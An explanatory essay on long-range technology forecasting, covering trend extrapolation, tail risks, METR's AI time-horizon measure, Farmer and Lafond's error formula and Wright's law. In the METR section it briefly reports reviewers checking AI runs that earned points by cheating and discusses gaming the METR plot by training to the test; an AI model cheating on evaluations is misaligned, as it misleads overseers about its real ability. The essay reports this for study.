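# Long-range technology forecasting: extrapolating beyond the data and allowing for tail risks

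## What the dispute is about

Long-range technology forecasting means predicting how a technology, and the society that uses it, will change over roughly the next ten years or more, the threshold Muehlhauser (2019) uses in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. Energy planners and pension funds need such forecasts because power stations and pension schemes last for decades. In recent years, much of the argument has been about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and how far to extrapolate beyond the measured data.

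An invented case illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that a household fabricator, a machine that prints small objects, cost $8,000 in 2016, $4,000 in 2021 and $2,000 in 2026, and that a statistics office recorded the price every year. Two forecasters, Petra and Hugh, study the series. Petra sees that the price halves every five years, forecasts $1,000 for 2031 and declines to go further. Hugh extends the trend through six halvings, to about $31 in 2056. He thinks that at that price most homes would own several fabricators, shops and container ports would have closed, and anyone could print a weapon that the police could not trace. Petra regards most of this as storytelling, while Hugh thinks she has left out everything a government would want to know.

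The argument between them uses a small statistical vocabulary, which the fabricator can illustrate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Using a pattern found in data to say what happens outside the range the data cover | Petra's $1,000 for 2031 and Hugh's $31 for 2056 |
| Forecast distribution | A set of probabilities over all possible outcomes | For 2031 Petra gives a 10% chance to a price below $700, 80% to one between $700 and $1,500, and 10% to a higher one |
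| Median | The value with half the probability on either side | Petra's median is $1,000: she thinks a higher price as likely as a lower one |
| Percentile | The value below which a stated percentage of the probability lies | Petra's 90th percentile is $1,500 |
| Structural break | A lasting change in the process behind a trend, after which the old trend no longer holds | In 2033 the manufacturers form a cartel and the price stops falling for good |
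| Tail | The outcomes at the far end of a forecast distribution, each unlikely | A price under $200 in 2031 |
| Fat tail | A tail in which probability falls so slowly with size that rare events can dominate the total | Most fabricator fires burn one kitchen, but one in a million burns a city and does more damage than all the others together |
| Unquantified risk | A risk that people have identified but for which no accepted method gives a probability | Someone uses a printed, untraceable weapon to kill a head of state |

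*The statistical forecasting perspective*, part of a textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, explains that statisticians usually use "the forecast" to mean the average of the forecast distribution. A single number doesn't show how much outcomes could vary, so the textbook's ten-year forecast of visitor numbers to Australia comes with ranges meant to hold 80% and 95% of the probability. A single number can also hide tail risk, the risk from unlikely outcomes that would do very great harm. Petra's median, for example, would stay at $1,000 even if the worst hundredth of her outcomes became far worse.

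### The case for staying close to the data

Petra's forecast has the advantage that it can be checked in 2031, when the statistics office will publish a price to compare with her figure of about $1,000. Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasts from past decades and found that many were too vague to check. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 was precise enough to judge, but nobody can say what counts as one of the "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" that a 1964 forecast expected by the same year. Forecasters seldom gave a numerical degree of confidence, and Muehlhauser found no sign that even the people behind the most prominent exercises ever went back to check their forecasts. He concluded that the record is too poor to show how well long-range forecasts do, so Hugh has no track record to point to.

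A measured series also limits wishful thinking. If Hugh owns shares in a fabricator company, his hopes can influence every step of his story, whereas anyone can redo Petra's arithmetic. She can also measure her own error with what forecasters call a hindcast, in which she forecasts the prices after 2021 from the earlier years alone and checks how far off she was.

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) turn this kind of caution into a general principle in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*. They argue that a forecaster should be conservative, meaning consistent with what people have learned about the present and the past. They derive 28 guidelines from the principle and report that 102 of the 105 papers they found with experimental comparisons support them. This is good evidence for caution as a habit but weaker evidence for any rule about thirty-year forecasts, since testing such a rule directly takes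 thirty years.

### The case for going beyond the data

Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, replied in the same journal issue that the conservative approach mainly extrapolates from the present, and stressed the importance of highly improbable events. Hugh makes a similar complaint. Nobody can record the price of a thing that does not exist yet, so data on the changes that would matter most to a society often do not exist when a forecast would be useful. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, expects most of the future economic gains from AI to come from tasks that AI systems cannot yet perform.

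Hugh also worries about how people read a forecast. A minister who receives only Petra's price forecast will find no mention of untraceable weapons, and may well take the omission as reassurance.

An experiment with weather models shows that a model can wrongly forecast safety when its training data leave out the dangerous cases. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of an AI weather model, FourCastNet, on records from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, another lacked a random portion of it, and another lacked every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes. The researchers then tested the models on Category 5 storms. The first two versions correctly forecast that such storms would intensify. But for Hurricane Lee, every run of the version trained without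 strong storms forecast weakening. The pressure it forecast never fell below 980 hectopascals, compared with a low of 960 in the weather record (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Because all the runs forecast weakening, the spread between them gave no indication that the storm might intensify.

The researchers could recognise the error because they had deleted the storms themselves and still had the full record. Nobody forecasting AI over thirty years has such a record to compare with. The experiment also doesn't support any particular account of what the missing data would show, including Hugh's.

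### Three questions that people run together

Petra and Hugh disagree about how far to extend a trend, whether to use evidence other than trends, and what to do about unquantified risks. They could argue for a long time without noticing that these are separate disagreements.

How far to extend a trend depends largely on how soon something might break it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) extends current trends to 2030 with little doubt, on the grounds that industrial plans, norms and habits change slowly over five years. For later decades, it warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks, might arrive at any moment and be radically transformative, although physical and supply constraints would probably delay its effects. Petra could give the same reason for stopping at 2031. That reason is a judgment about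 structural breaks, which Petra could not get from fitting a line to past prices, however carefully.

Even a forecaster who keeps to a short horizon can want evidence other than trends, such as physical laws, costs, incentives and historical analogies. Armstrong and colleagues require it, since their conservative forecaster must "seek out and use all knowledge relevant to the problem". Lerner and Cerf report that, as a remedy, the weather researchers want to build more mathematics and physics into the AI models. Meteorologists have well-tested equations to add, but forecasters of AI have nothing so firm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised. It suggests that narrative methods may be especially useful for thinking about qualitative breaks from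 trend. One such method is the scenario, a written account of one way the future could unfold.

How to respond to a risk that has no probability attached is partly a policy question. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using probabilities of AI-caused extinction to set policy, because they find no sound basis for the figures. Someone could agree and still want precautions. Petra might refuse to forecast anything past 2031 and yet support a register of fabricator owners, because a register is cheap. Hugh might trust his curve to 2056 and still do nothing about printed weapons, because he has no probability to enter in his cost-benefit calculation.

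### Two readings of the history of technology

Both positions have a long history in the debate about AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace this history through the writings of prominent figures on each side. They ask why people disagree about whether AGI will transform society at all, and set aside whether it would do good or harm.

Fisher and Severini call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and they divide each camp into a strong and a weak variant. Strong transformationalists hold that radical change is inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, grants that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. But he argues that each technology builds on earlier ones, so a succession of ever steeper S-curves adds up to exponential growth. Weak transformationalists, such as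 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think radical change is likely if present trends continue and machines far more intelligent than people are feasible. Weak skeptics also forecast over long periods, but they use different models or expect slower growth. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead. Fisher and Severini note that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

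Fisher and Severini find that these positions rest on disagreements about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time span is suitable for technological predictions, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They treat the last question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, which are lagging sectors that hold back the sectors that depend on them. If innovations gain on bottlenecks, each advance makes the next one easier and growth accelerates. If bottlenecks gain, progress takes more and more effort. Skeptics can cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Fisher and Severini argue that no scientific proof is available for any of these questions, so the dispute is mainly a philosophical one between different views of how technology has changed and will change.

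The most telling example is the dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a weak skeptic whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis thinks the growth that Kurzweil calls exponential is the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Both kinds of curve have led to wrong forecasts. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72%, though he called the figure notional. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that by 2025 at the latest progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

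Fisher and Severini also say that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument because they have to defend a claim on each of the three points. This is persuasive against anyone who calls the transformation inevitable, but much less so against someone who gives it a modest probability. If three independent claims each have a 50% chance of being true, there is still a one in eight chance that all three are true.

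*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) partly supports Fisher and Severini's diagnosis with evidence from outside the texts they chose. The study used a set of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts. They disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. The support is only partial because beliefs about causes are not purely philosophical, and Koçak and colleagues presume that evidence could settle some of them.

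*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics work through their differences for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Many sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other species after a more intelligent one arrived, and its members were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. This difference resembles the clash over history that Fisher and Severini describe, but both groups put the chance of AI outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100 at around 90%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The worried group's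 median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The institute picked people who disagreed strongly, so we can't infer much about opinion in general from the size of the gap.

Some sceptics now also concede that machines could in principle match human abilities, including Williams (2026) in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He lists among the year's results a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's model Claude. He says the case for imminent superintelligence rests partly on trends, such as the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, which has doubled every three to four months since 2024. The default objection, as he describes it, is that changes on this scale almost never happen, so the claim that one is a few years away needs extraordinary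 evidence. Williams broadly shares this doubt but does not think it decisive. He doubts the speed and scale of the change but accepts its direction.

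## Choosing a quantity to forecast

Williams cites the trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, which is among the most widely quoted trends in AI forecasting. A forecaster has to decide whether task length is a good quantity to extrapolate before deciding how far to extrapolate it.

A quantity suits extrapolation when it has a stable unit, a long record, no nearby limit and a known link to the event that matters. The fabricator's price meets these criteria only moderately well. Dollars are a stable unit once the statistics office corrects for inflation, but if the 2016 machine printed only plastic and the 2026 machine prints steel, the office has recorded the prices of two different products. Ten years is a short record for Hugh's thirty-year forecast. If the motors and metal in a fabricator cost $200, the price can't fall to the $31 he forecasts. The price also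 has no known link to what Hugh cares about, because nobody has measured how shops or weapons respond to it.

Most AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, are harder to forecast usefully. Sarma and colleagues note that the leading ones often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum and the test can no longer tell them apart. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, this leaves no long trend to extend, and nobody can forecast 2035 scores on tests that do not exist yet. Sarma and colleagues have more confidence in trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware. But a forecaster who uses them still has to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need.

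### Why the scale matters

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary scale. A rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% therefore covers the same distance as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, although the second adds five times as many correct answers.

Extrapolating a straight line on the wrong scale gives a false date. On an ordinary scale, the best straight line through the fabricator's three prices reaches zero in late 2028, which would mean the machines were free. On a logarithmic scale, the prices lie exactly on a straight line that passes $1,000 in 2031 and never reaches zero.

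Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate because they cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the best system scored 2% on a test in January 2023, 4% a year later, then 8%, then 16% in January 2026, and a forecaster wants to know when the score will reach 90%. The table shows the result of extending a straight line through the last two scores on three scales. The log-odds scale is a logarithmic scale for the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which is 16 to 84 for a score of 16%.

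| Scale | What the straight line holds constant | Date for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The score gains 8 percentage points a year | Spring 2035 |
| Log-odds | The ratio of right to wrong answers grows about 2.2 times a year | Late 2030 |
| Logarithmic | The score doubles every year | Mid-2028 |

The same two scores give dates almost seven years apart. The ordinary scale is a poor choice because a straight line assumes equal yearly gains, and the actual gains were 2, 4 and 8 points. A straight line on the logarithmic scale fits the record perfectly but would pass 100% before the end of 2028. The log-odds scale fits nearly as well and cannot give a score above 100%, so it is the most sensible of the three, though four scores are weak evidence for any of them.

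### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised a quantity called the time horizon that avoids some of these problems. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which puts a ten-second task and an eight-hour one on the same scale. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow attempt distorts the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.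 An AI system then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs that earned points by cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write this curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. Take an invented system with h at two hours and b at 1. It has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 20% on an eight-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour. A great many test results have now become one number, and METR can plot that number against the date on which each system came out.

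People often misread time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take humans. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that the system has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also those of a newcomer to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

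### How precise the number is

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR, one of the original study's main authors admitted having no idea whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours (METR, 2026).

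METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of any single system's horizon. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every system's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. A systematic error in those timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

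That reassurance does not apply to errors that grow with the length of the task. METR's enlarged set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, recent progress looks faster than it was. The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. For systems released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old set and 131 days with the new one, which over two years means 21-fold and 48-fold growth respectively.

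Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in human time do not mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system that improved modestly while in the 2-to-30-minute range would appear to leap ahead.

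An AI system's time horizon also depends heavily on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems perceived images poorly.

This becomes a serious difficulty once horizons reach months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. The METR note discusses what a three-year horizon would mean. The system might be able to replace a person who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or it might do the whole job unaided. None of the test's tasks involve such feedback, so the results can't distinguish between the two. Task length is also hard to define at this scale. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths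 problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a good part of many three-year projects would divide up in the same way. Two careful forecasters could therefore extend the same curve to "three years" and be predicting different things.

### Precise questions and vague ones

A quantity can be measured exactly and still not capture what matters. The philosopher Toby Ord accepts a vaguer measure to avoid this problem. He wants to forecast when AI will change civilisation dramatically, for example by becoming able to take over from humanity if its aims were bad, by making half of all people permanently unemployable, or by doubling the world's rate of technological progress. He compares this threshold to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers cannot say at which step they enter the cloud, but they can see it from the valley and have good reason to bring ropes. The concept becomes less useful as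 the threshold gets closer.

A reader objected that Ord's examples differ greatly from one another and that each is vague. People could argue for years over whether AI "could take over", and permanent unemployability is hard to tell from ordinary unemployment. Measurable milestones are better for settling arguments about dates.

Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know when work on AI safety has to be finished. With a more precise question, such as when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecaster still has to work out how that date relates to the deadline. Such a question also draws attention to the last 1%, which might be jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons and that have little to do with the danger.

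The choice of definition can affect a forecast more than any evidence about AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording the same definition shifted answers by ten to fifteen years.

Ord is right that a planner should think about the event that matters, even if it is hard to define precisely. But his threshold gives others no way to find out that he was wrong, and even he would find it difficult. A workable compromise is to forecast something measurable and state its link to the larger event as a separate judgment. Hugh, for instance, could forecast the floor space of shops in 2040, which a surveyor can check, and then estimate how likely it is that society has been transformed if the floor space has halved. Critics could then challenge the second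 claim without disputing the first.

### Signs of a badly chosen quantity

The easiest warning sign to spot is saturation, when a test has too few tasks that the system fails to set an upper limit on its ability, as the tasks it passes set a lower one. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, the resulting estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

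Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks again leave some room to measure further improvement, but at this pace the best systems would be completing month-long tasks in well under a year.

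Training to the test is harder to detect. Tasks that a computer can grade are convenient for METR, but also for developers, who can use them as training material. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the test had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, so solving one or two more could raise a system's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, areas that OpenAI had openly targeted. Even without cheating, the score will rise faster than general ability if developers work hardest on the skills in the test.

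The most worrying sign is a measure that rises while its supposed effects lag behind. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks involve no other people and mistakes are seldom penalized. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tries to measure the gap between benchmark results and performance at work. From records of how staff use AI, he calculates that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates of these task lengths based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

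Part of that gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR measures a task by how long it takes a newcomer. A specialist might be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of three to four times. A constant difference in units also would not explain Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months of data from one company are not conclusive, but they give forecasters some reason to doubt that the time horizon is a good stand-in for useful work.

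METR's own tests in November support the same conclusion. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, though Newsroom America reports that the newest systems had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

METR has also tried a unit closer to economic effects. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human experts achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible, and six systems scored between $0 and $3,300. Money is a familiar unit, and the method has no pass mark that every system may eventually reach. But the human side of the comparison relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of their effort. There may also be a limit to how much faster the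 training can get, since entrants have already cut it from about 45 minutes to under two.

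## Extending a trend and calculating its error

Extending a trend takes a minute with a calculator, but working out how far the extended line is likely to miss is harder. Petra can run hindcasts on the fabricator's price, but ten years of data give her only a handful, and none can test a thirty-year forecast. To get more hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond (2015) pooled the cost records of dozens of technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They assumed that every record follows the same kind of process, derived how large the forecast errors should then be, and compared the result with the errors in thousands of hindcasts.

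### A random walk with drift

The model describes the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + n

Here μ is the drift and n is the shock, which comes from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. A drift of −0.10 lowers the cost by nearly 10% in a year without a shock. With a volatility of 0.15, shocks typically move the cost by about 15% in either direction.

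Shocks are permanent in this random walk model. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 15% more expensive this year, the model forecasts from the higher price. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line through all the log costs and treat each departure from it as temporary, so the price should soon return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

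The forecast starts from the latest log cost and adds the estimated drift once for each year ahead. The estimated drift is the average of the past yearly changes. These changes add up to the difference between the first and last log costs, so the average depends on those two costs alone, and an unusual first or last year can skew the whole forecast. The costs in between affect only the estimate of volatility.

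### Where the error formula comes from

Suppose the forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and wants to look t years ahead. There will be t new shocks in that time, each with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of K². The variances of independent shocks add, so together they contribute a variance of tK².

The forecaster has also misjudged the drift, because shocks disturbed the past changes too. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats the same mistake in each of the t years, which multiplies the error by t and its variance by t². That contributes t²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

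K² × (t + t²/m)

The forecaster doesn't know K either, and has to estimate it from the same m changes. With few changes, the estimate can by luck be far too small, and the eventual error then looks enormous beside it. Allowing for this replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has wider tails and, in this case, a variance of (m − 1)/(m − 3). The mean squared error, measured in units of the estimated yearly volatility, is therefore

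(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The fraction in front is 1.07 for 30 yearly changes and 2 for five. The formula breaks down with three or fewer. Inside the brackets, t is the effect of future shocks and t²/m is the effect of misjudging the drift. The two are equal when t equals m, which is also the limit under a common rule of thumb that a trend should be extended only as far forward as it reaches back. The typical error in log cost grows with the square root of t when t is much smaller than m, and almost in proportion to t when t is much larger.

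### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical technology costs $100 today, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead from 30 yearly changes, the formula gives 29/27 × (10 + 100/30), or about 14.3. The square root is 3.8, and multiplying by the volatility gives 0.57. This is the error in the logarithm of cost, so the error in cost is a factor of e^0.57, or about 1.8.

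| Years ahead | Central forecast | Typical error with 30 yearly changes | Typical error with 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | $37 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 3.2 |
| 20 | $14 | factor of 2.5 | factor of 8.3 |
| 30 | $5 | factor of 3.3 | factor of 22 |

A factor of 1.8 means that, roughly two times in three, the cost in ten years will be between $21 and $65. At thirty years the range is wide, from about $1.50 to $17, but still far below $100. A forecast based on only five yearly changes is much less certain. Its typical range reaches $113 at twenty years, so a forecaster can't be confident that the technology will get cheaper at all.

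The same calculation applies to the fabricator, which has ten yearly changes on record. If its volatility is 0.10, the model gives an 80% range of about $690 to $1,460 for 2031, close to the one Petra chose. The 80% range around Hugh's 2056 forecast of $31 is about $7 to $142. He could defend a forecast that wide, but he would have to say whether the shops still close if a fabricator costs $142.

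### Thousands of hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors and wind turbines to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each technology and every possible past year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the five yearly changes before it, then forecast every later year on record. This allowed 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that looked no more than 20 years ahead. Five changes are very little data for an estimate, but a short window leaves more years for testing the forecasts.

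The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice the predicted value. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to momentum, since unusually fast or slow years tend to come in a row. They changed the model so that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. With the carry-over set at 0.63 for every technology, the model matched both the size of the real errors across the 20 years and the spread of individual errors well. In the invented example with 30 yearly changes, this correction raises the typical error from 1.8 to 2.1 at ten years and from 3.3 to about 5 at thirty.

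Part of that match is built in, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to make the errors fit. When they estimated the carry-over separately for each technology, it averaged only about 0.25, a value their tests reject. The match is still informative, because a single adjustable number would not normally reproduce errors at 20 different distances. They say the records are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified.

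Some of the 53 trends had structural breaks, and the measured errors include their effects. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic about progress, although few records reach that far. Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond mainly tested. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, so forecasts of steep trends should have wider ranges.

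The thirty-year figures are extrapolations, because only five of the 53 records are long enough to test a forecast that far ahead: transistors, memory chips, milk, magnesium and aluminium. Applying the formula to AI would also take it beyond the data. Nearly all the records are costs or prices, and only one technology, DNA sequencing, got cheaper by more than half in an average year. The time horizons that METR measures have recently been growing about eightfold or more a year, far outside the range in which anyone has checked the formula.

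### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future prices for solar modules, the panels without their mountings and electronics. In 2013 modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The price had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980, with a volatility of 0.15. Using 33 yearly price changes and the correction for momentum, they estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

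Their settings imply a central forecast of about $0.25 for 2025, with a 95% range from $0.05 to about $1.20. The trade publication PV Tech reported a US price of just over $0.28 in the three months to November 2025, or roughly $0.20 in 2013 dollars. The central forecast was about 25% too high. Trade barriers make modules more expensive in the United States than in most countries, but even a world price of half the US price would fall within the range.

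This is a success for the method, but an easy one, because the range runs from a sixteenfold fall in price to a rise of almost half. We also can't tell from one technology whether 95% ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. The price history in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) is itself pieced together from three sources, the latest of which covers modules sold in Europe.

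### Technologies missing from the test

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear power, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. They said they wanted to study technologies that improve, which is reasonable for their research, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will improve.

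The researchers decided which technologies to drop by looking at the full records, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Someone planning a power station in the 1960s could not have known which technologies would be dropped. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. A forecaster who saw nuclear power and solar panels as two promising young technologies would have needed a method that worked for both.

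The 66 technologies were not a random sample either. Farmer and Lafond took whatever records they could find in published work, and people seldom publish decades of cost data on inventions that never sold. They checked that the results held up when they removed half of the 53 technologies at random. This shows that the results don't depend on a few technologies, but it can't reveal a bias that all 53 share.

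The selection probably undermines confidence in a trend's direction more than it undermines the error formula. A random walk can also describe a flat or rising cost. The price of coal, for example, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and "no change" would have been a decent forecast throughout. But Farmer and Lafond don't report how their formula performs on the 13 technologies they dropped. Someone forecasting a new technology should start by assuming a substantial chance that its cost won't fall at all. That chance was about one in five in their collection and is likely to be higher among inventions in general.

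### Wright's law

The random walk uses time as its only predictor. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in his 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, uses experience instead. It holds that each doubling of cumulative production, meaning all the units ever made, cuts unit cost by a constant percentage. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) put the cut at 23% for solar modules in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

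They modeled Wright's law as a random walk in which the yearly change in log cost is a constant, ω, times the change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. They then ran hindcasts on 51 technologies, using the actual production figures for the forecast years. Even with this information, Wright's law did only slightly better than the simple time trend.

The reason is that cumulative production usually grows at a fairly steady rate. If it grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount r, and Wright's law changes the log cost by ω times r every year, which is a constant drift. For solar modules, ω times r was −0.1209, and the drift estimated from prices alone was −0.1213. Yearly production can be erratic, but cumulative production adds up decades of output, which smooths out most of the jumps. Lafond and colleagues show that when production grows by about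 10% a year, the growth of cumulative production has only about a twentieth of the variance of the growth of yearly production.

Other comparisons had similar results. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies and ranked Wright's law first, though Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with the time trend. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and notes that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

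The two laws give different forecasts when production departs from its trend. If governments double their orders for solar panels, Wright's law forecasts a lower price, while the forecast from the time trend stays the same. This makes Wright's law more useful for policy, provided that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues warn that the correlation is well established but the causal link is not. Cheaper panels also sell better, so lower costs can increase production.

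To forecast cost for a particular year, a forecaster also has to forecast production, which can be harder. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy in a straight line on a logarithmic scale and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They gave no error range and warned that production seems more likely than cost to stray from an exponential trend. PV Tech puts solar generation in 2024 at just over 2,000 terawatt-hours, about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its energy, so solar will almost certainly not reach 20% by 2027. Farmer and Lafond compared their extrapolation with an expert scenario in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050, and that figure may well prove too low. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues find that wind and solar power typically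 grow steadily for long periods, interrupted by pulses of faster growth.

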